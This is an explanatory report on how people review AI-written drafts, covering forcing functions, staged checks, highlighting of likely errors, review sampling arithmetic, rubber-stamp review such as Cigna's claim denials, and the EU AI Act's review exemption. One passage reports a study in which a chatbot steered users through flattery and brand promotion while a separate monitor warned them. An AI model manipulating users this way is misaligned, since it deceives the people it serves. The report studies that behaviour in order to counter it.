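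Checking that a source supports a claim is harder, because the software has to interpret both. *Search Arena* used an AI model to do this in its analysis. Such a tool can be useful even if it makes mistakes. Suppose a long report has 100 citations, five of which don't support their claims, and the tool flags 80% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. It will flag about 14, including four of the five bad ones. At two minutes each, checking those 14 would take the employee under half an hour, compared with more than three hours for all 100.

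The fifth bad citation is now among 86 that the tool has passed, and she is unlikely to open it. A green tick beside each of the 86 would probably make her even less likely to. In the car experiment, red marks alone worked about as well as red and green together, so a designer could leave out the green ticks with little loss.

Penalties give people a reason to check only if they know the AI might be wrong and expect someone to notice its mistakes. One of the lawyers in Mata said he hadn't realised that ChatGPT could invent cases, so the threat of a fine couldn't have made him check for fake ones. Lawyers now have plenty of warning and opponents who will check their citations, but an office worker whose footnotes nobody opens has much less reason to fear being caught.

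A manager could change that by opening two footnotes at random in every briefing. If a briefing has 20 footnotes and two are wrong, he has about a 19% chance of finding at least one error. Over ten briefings like this, the chance rises to about 89%. Each check would take him a few minutes, and the employee would know that he is likely to catch her before long if she never opens her sources.

He could also require the employee to type in the figure she found in the source, instead of adding a footnote. For the 12%, she would have to open the spreadsheet, where she would see 2%. She could still copy the number from the draft, but she would then be lying about what she had read, which most people are less willing to do than skip a check. Nobody seems to have tested such a rule, and in a long document it would be practical only for the most important claims.

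## Whether review in stages catches more errors

With staged review, a later check may catch what an earlier one missed, whereas a pause, a longer deadline and a citation rule all depend on one person deciding to check.

For the bus briefing, the employee could first spend three minutes looking through the file and writing down what she expects to read, such as roughly flat passenger numbers and a short renewal. The AI then writes the draft, and a program compares every figure with the spreadsheet. A colleague who hasn't seen the prompt reads the draft alongside the contract. Finally, the manager who will answer for the briefing decides whether it is ready for this meeting and these readers. If the colleague takes 12 minutes, the whole process fits easily into the hour before noon.

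| Stage | Failure it addresses | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| User's own outline or answer | She takes the AI's version as her starting point | Anything she doesn't know enough to expect |
| Automated checks | Wrong figures, invented sources, code that doesn't run | Facts that nobody asked for and the draft leaves out |
| Reader who did not write the prompt | Gaps and assumptions in the user's request | Errors that seem plausible to both of them |
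| Release | A correct text goes to the wrong people or at the wrong time | Wrong details, if the manager relies on the earlier stages |

Adding a second reader helps more than giving the first reader extra time only if the second notices different things. In the earlier example, a reviewer with too many drafts had a 1 − e^(−t/6) chance of finding an error in t minutes. If she spends eight minutes on a draft, her chance is 74%. If she and a colleague spend four minutes each and search in the same way, their combined chance is also 74%. If each spends only two minutes because the other is checking too, it falls to 49%.

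The trials below each tested one or two of these stages on their own. None of them tested a second reader.

### Writing an answer before seeing the AI's

Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, tested forcing functions on short written answers. They asked 34 employees of a large company to each answer eight questions about its rules on topics like parental leave and travel. For each question, participants had a reference document (555 words on average) and an AI answer that they could use, edit or ignore. Four of the eight AI answers were hallucinations that sounded relevant but had no support in the document.

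Each participant used one of three forcing functions on half of the questions. One group had to write an answer before seeing the AI's. Another had to read the document first. The third saw coloured highlights on the sentences in the document closest in meaning to the AI's answer.

The researchers scored the final answers with six yes-or-no questions about whether they were faithful to the document, accurate and complete. The average score was 5.77 when the AI's answer was sound and 4.34 when it was a hallucination. None of the forcing functions significantly reduced this gap. Scores were slightly better overall with a forcing function, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). With only about 11 people in each group, the study could have missed a useful benefit.

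Forcing functions also had little overreliance to prevent. People used some of the AI's text on about 92% of the questions when it was sound, but on only 13% when it was a hallucination. The document was on their screen, they were told to check the AI's answer against it, and most of them evidently did. Answer quality may have differed between the two sets of questions partly because people had to write their answers without help when the AI hallucinated. The four questions with hallucinations also differed from the other four and may have been harder.

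Writing an answer before seeing the AI's may not help people catch errors if they have nothing to compare the AI's answer with. One participant first wrote, "I am sorry but I do not have that information", then saw the AI's answer and replaced hers with its unsupported claim about losing benefits.

Other participants combined the AI's text with their own. The AI's answer to one question was wrong, allowing an employee to use the company credit card to book a hotel for a personal trip. Some people kept that sentence and added the correct rule, to use a personal card. Answering first reduced overreliance in the alien puzzles, where a player had to choose one medicine, but a writer can keep two contradictory answers.

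Participants had mixed opinions of the extra steps. Some liked having their own answer to compare with the AI's, while one complained that editing someone else's work is always easier than starting from scratch. Another said the colours nearly always marked the wrong passage. When the forcing function was absent, the group that wrote first also used the AI's text more often than the colour group (61% against 42% of questions), although this difference was not statistically significant either (p = 0.09). Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that these participants were making up for their earlier effort.

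An outline is probably most useful to the employee when she can base it on data, such as the passenger totals. Spending three minutes on those totals instead of guessing would give her a figure to compare with the 12%.

### Asking about the AI's plan

Some AI tools also produce a plan listing the steps the AI intends to take. Checking a plan could be quicker than checking the whole draft, and it may reveal that the AI has misunderstood the task.

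Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about the plan make people notice its mistakes. They had 214 British and American adults review a plan and a draft for each of five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and tidying the minutes of a council meeting. In three of the tasks, the researchers planted an error in the plan and let it carry over into the draft. One plan contained a wrong step, one left out a necessary step, and one added irrelevant steps.

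Participants judged how ready the draft was, completed a forcing function, then judged its readiness again and wrote feedback. The control group only clicked a button marked "Proceed". A second group picked a step of the plan and identified an assumption behind it. A third chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. The last group did both exercises.

People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, and people who considered what might go wrong accepted the most. That difference was significant (p = 0.008), but neither group differed significantly from the people who just clicked "Proceed". The experiment supports asking about assumptions rather than about what might go wrong, but it doesn't establish that either question is better than asking no question. Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the assumptions question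 reduced overreliance.

A further analysis in the appendix, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, makes the result harder to interpret. Adjusted accuracy was 33% for the assumptions group, 52% for the control group and 58% for the what-if group. This reverses the order in the main results, though the paper describes the two analyses as consistent.

The researchers may have coded right answers as wrong and wrong answers as right in this analysis. It also shows people doing better on the tasks with planted errors, while the main results show them doing worse. If the coding was reversed, the adjusted accuracy would be about 67% with the assumptions question and 48% without it, which would be stronger evidence than the main results that the question helps. This is only a guess, and someone would have to rerun the analysis to check it.

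The questions did not seem to burden people much, since ratings of overall workload did not differ significantly among the four groups, although the paper does not report how long people took. People who answered both questions found them more helpful than did people who answered only one, but they did not accept significantly fewer flawed drafts. An employer who chose between these designs by asking staff which one helped could easily pick the two-question design and get no benefit from the extra question.

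Interviews with 12 other people suggest how such a question could help. Seven had opened the source material only after the AI had written its plan and draft. The questions often prompted people to return to the source, including some who had barely looked at it before. One participant had skimmed a draft and didn't know how to start checking it. When asked about assumptions, she went back to one step and noticed that the AI was relying on information that wasn't in the source. Six of the 12 preferred the assumptions question, four preferred the what-if question, and one preferred no question.

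### Marking the passages that need attention

Automated checks can also direct a reader to particular passages. Researchers from MIT and the consulting firm Accenture tested this with Accenture's business research staff. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes the test but doesn't give the number of participants.

Participants had 70 hours to submit two executive summaries of company profiles. They received text from ChatGPT, could use as much of it as they liked, and could consult any source. One group saw plain text. A second group saw orange highlights on statements that were probably false and a blue list of items requested in the prompt but missing from the text. A third group saw all of this plus purple highlights on text that was probably right.

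| | No highlights | Errors and omissions | Errors, omissions and text probably right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions caught | 17% | 54% | 48% |
| Extra time, first summary | – | Not significant | 43% |
| Extra time, second summary | – | Not significant | 61% |

People without highlights also missed 31% more errors in the first summary than people with them, and 10% more in the second.

The purple highlights seem to have been a poor use of time. People who saw all three colours would need another 26 to 37 minutes for a summary that would otherwise take an hour, and they caught no more omissions than people who saw only the warnings. Marking what is probably right added little, as with the coloured numbers in the car experiment.

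The largest improvement was in omissions, which readers and AI judges often miss. But the missing items were ones the prompt had requested, so a tool could find them by comparing the prompt with the output. If the employee asks for the price, the term and the renewal date, and the briefing gives only two of them, a program can identify the third. If she forgot to ask for the renewal date, the program can't detect its absence this way, and a colleague who hasn't read her prompt is more likely to wonder when the contract ends.

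A real tool would probably work less well than the one in the experiment, because the researchers prepared the highlights partly by hand. They described the highlights to participants as a feature that Accenture might develop. They also left some errors unmarked to see whether people would notice them. The article gives no separate results for these errors, so it is unclear whether the highlights made people more careful with the rest of the text or led them to assume it was fine.

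Highlighting had no significant effect on people's trust in AI tools or their willingness to use them. All three groups felt about equally aware of which errors to look for, although some groups had caught far more than others. The summaries they submitted were 60% to 80% identical to ChatGPT's text, which suggests that most people corrected its draft instead of writing their own. That may be sensible if the draft is good, but any mistakes in its structure or emphasis are likely to remain.

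A warning may not work better when people have to respond to it. In a trial with 150 people, Poonsiriwong and colleagues had a chatbot steer participants towards certain choices, for example by flattering them or promoting a brand, while it helped them plan a trip and prepare a presentation. A separate program monitored the conversation and warned some participants when this happened.

People without warnings followed 71.7% of the chatbot's steered recommendations, while people warned at the time followed 53.7%. People who also had to write a reply to the warning followed 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either figure. Eighty per cent of participants never reported any of the manipulation, so a warning can apparently change what people choose without teaching them to spot manipulation. These warnings concerned a chatbot that was trying to influence decisions, and a warning about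 a wrong figure in a document might work differently.

Showing people only part of an explanation can also help. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) describes two studies of AI suggestions that came with a full explanation, a partial one or none. In the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Partial explanations, which leave people to work out the rest, reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, showing the complete solution reduced it more, so holding back evidence to make people think may be a mistake when the evidence is easy to check.

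### Where forcing functions failed

The clearest negative result comes from psychiatry, not from generated text. In the violence-risk experiment mentioned earlier (Vejandla and colleagues, 2026; 373 participants), a biased AI gave the advice, and none of the three forcing functions reduced that bias in people's decisions. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, the forcing functions failed particularly among people who did not enjoy effortful thinking.

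This fits Buçinca and colleagues' meal-planning study, in which people who enjoyed such thinking also benefited more. The pattern is awkward for employers, who would most like to help the staff least inclined to think hard about a draft.

Whether this kind of review helps may also depend on the kind of error. A forcing function gives people a chance to notice that something is wrong, but a biased recommendation about one patient can look reasonable. Someone would have to compare many cases to see that the AI treats one group more harshly, or many briefings to see that it describes one bus company a little too kindly.

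Changing the form of the advice worked better in an earlier experiment on a similar task. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022) had 438 clinicians and 516 other people decide whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often in emergencies involving African-American or Muslim men. When the AI only flagged a feature of the case, without recommending a response, their decisions stayed unbiased.

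An automated check on the bus briefing could follow the same principle by reporting that the draft gives a fall of 12% and the spreadsheet 2%, without rewriting the sentence. The employee would then have to find out which figure is right. But people may also ignore a flag when the program is correct, as it usually will be about a plain mismatch with the spreadsheet.

People also tend to dislike steps that make them think. An expert quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects doctors and lawyers to accept such steps more readily than consumers, who usually abandon tools that demand effort. An employer can require staff to use a tool, but it can't easily stop them from clicking through the steps without thinking.

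### Which drafts should get the full process

Few organisations could spare the time to put every email through four stages. The reviewer has 240 minutes a day for 60 drafts, three of which contain a serious error. They can spend four minutes on each draft, or spend the full 12 minutes on 20 of them and release the other 40 unread.

| How she spends the 240 minutes | Errors missed, out of 3 |
|---|---|
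| 12 minutes on 20 drafts chosen at random | 2.1 |
| 4 minutes on all 60 drafts | 1.5 |
| 12 minutes on 20 drafts that contain 80% of the errors | 0.9 |

A reviewer who carefully checks a random third of the drafts catches fewer errors than if she quickly checks all of them, because two thirds of the errors are in drafts she never reads. Careful checks catch more only if she can guess which drafts contain the errors. She finds 86% of the errors in drafts she reads for 12 minutes and 49% in those she reads for four, so the 20 drafts she chooses must contain at least 56% of all the errors for careful checks to be worthwhile.

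Choosing the drafts also takes time. If she spends a minute on each of the 60 to decide which are risky, she has only nine minutes left for each of the 20 she picks, and those 20 must contain about 63% of the errors. A rule that needs no reading would take less time, such as always checking drafts that contain figures or that go outside the organisation.

Such a rule can also depend on how much harm an error would cause, which is often easier to judge in advance than accuracy. She may not know which drafts contain mistakes, but she can see that one goes to the bus company and another announces a staff lunch. If errors are equally likely in every draft, but 20 drafts account for 80% of the harm that errors could cause, the same arithmetic applies to the harm.

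The selection could stop working without anyone noticing, because nobody reads the other 40 drafts. She could read two of them at random each day, for 12 minutes each, and read slightly less of the 20 risky ones. She would then miss about 0.97 errors a day instead of 0.92. These spot checks would find an error about every 39 working days if the selection captures 80% of the errors, and about every 12 if it has become no better than chance. She would still be slow to detect a failure, but without the checks she would have to wait for complaints.

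### How a stage becomes nominal

A review stage is nominal when it remains in the process but no longer tests anything. The employee might generate the draft first and write her outline from it. Her colleague might get the draft five minutes before the deadline, see that the program has passed every figure, and approve it. The manager might then release it because it has already gone through the earlier stages.

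People can also complete a forcing function without thinking. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, the questions had no right or wrong answers, and participants had to answer only one to continue. They usually answered more, but the researchers offered a bonus for good feedback. Someone with 20 briefings to send could pick the first option every time.

People also pay less attention to warnings they see repeatedly, according to computer security research cited by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, though changing how the warnings looked slowed the decline. People will probably learn to dismiss a program's warnings if it flags ten correct figures for every wrong one.

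The American health insurer Cigna is an extreme example from outside generative AI. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A system called PxDx flagged claims where the diagnosis was not one Cigna accepted for the treatment. Doctors then signed the denials in batches, and one former Cigna doctor told the reporters, "We literally click and submit."

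Reviewing 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each takes about 100 hours, while reading each for one minute would take 5,000 hours. Doctors may have reviewed a few claims carefully, but the average time is too short for them to have opened most of the files.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said the system was meant to speed up payment for certain routine tests. It has also said that PxDx is a simple code-matching tool that does not use AI, and that the reviews don't prevent anyone from getting care because they take place after treatment. But a patient who has already had a test may still have to pay for it.

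The software's speed made it possible to flag so many claims, but Cigna's incentives probably mattered at least as much. A doctor who read a file and found the claim valid would have cost Cigna money. When Cigna wrongly rejected a claim, the patient bore the loss unless she appealed, and Cigna estimated in an internal document obtained by ProPublica that only 5% would. Checking therefore spared Cigna almost no loss. A city department that sends out a wrong figure usually has to deal with the consequences itself, so it has more reason to make sure its reviewers actually check.

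Approval times can help an employer spot a review stage that exists in name only. An 800-word briefing takes more than three minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so a colleague who approves it after 20 seconds hasn't read it all. A long time is weaker evidence that she did, because she may have left the document open during a phone call.

The number of drafts a reviewer sends back can also help show whether she is still checking them. If she reads 60 drafts a day for four minutes each and three of them contain serious errors, she should find about seven a week, and the chance of finding none is less than one in a thousand. If she sends none back in a week, either the drafts have become much better or she has stopped checking them.

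The employer could tell which by adding a few known errors to the drafts and counting how many she catches, as long as someone removes the ones she misses before release. Telling her what she missed could also help, since people searching for rare targets did better after short periods in which targets were frequent and they received feedback. She may resent the test, and she might start looking only for the kind of error her employer plants.

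### What the EU AI Act accepts as review

Human review can also affect whether organisations must disclose AI use. Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026, requires organisations to disclose when AI has generated or altered text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. They are also exempt if the law authorises the use for detecting or prosecuting crime.

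The bus briefing is an internal document, so the rule doesn't cover it. A local newspaper that publishes an AI-written article about the contract would have to label it, unless someone has reviewed the article and the paper also takes editorial responsibility for it.

The Act doesn't define human review or editorial control. It sets no minimum time, number of readers or amount of editing, and it doesn't require the reviewer to open a source. In December 2025, the European Commission published a first draft of a voluntary code of practice on labelling AI content. Under the draft, publishers that use the exemption would record who was responsible, how they organised the review and when someone approved the final version. These records make it harder to invent a review afterwards, but an editor who approved an article in ten seconds could still fill them in truthfully.

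The exemption gives publishers a reason to review AI text and make someone responsible for it, although Article 50(4) doesn't require them to tell readers who that is. But it gives a publisher that would rather not label its articles no reason to check them more carefully than a regulator would require. A quick skim could then leave readers worse off than no review, if it misses the errors but lets the publisher drop the label that might have made readers check for themselves.
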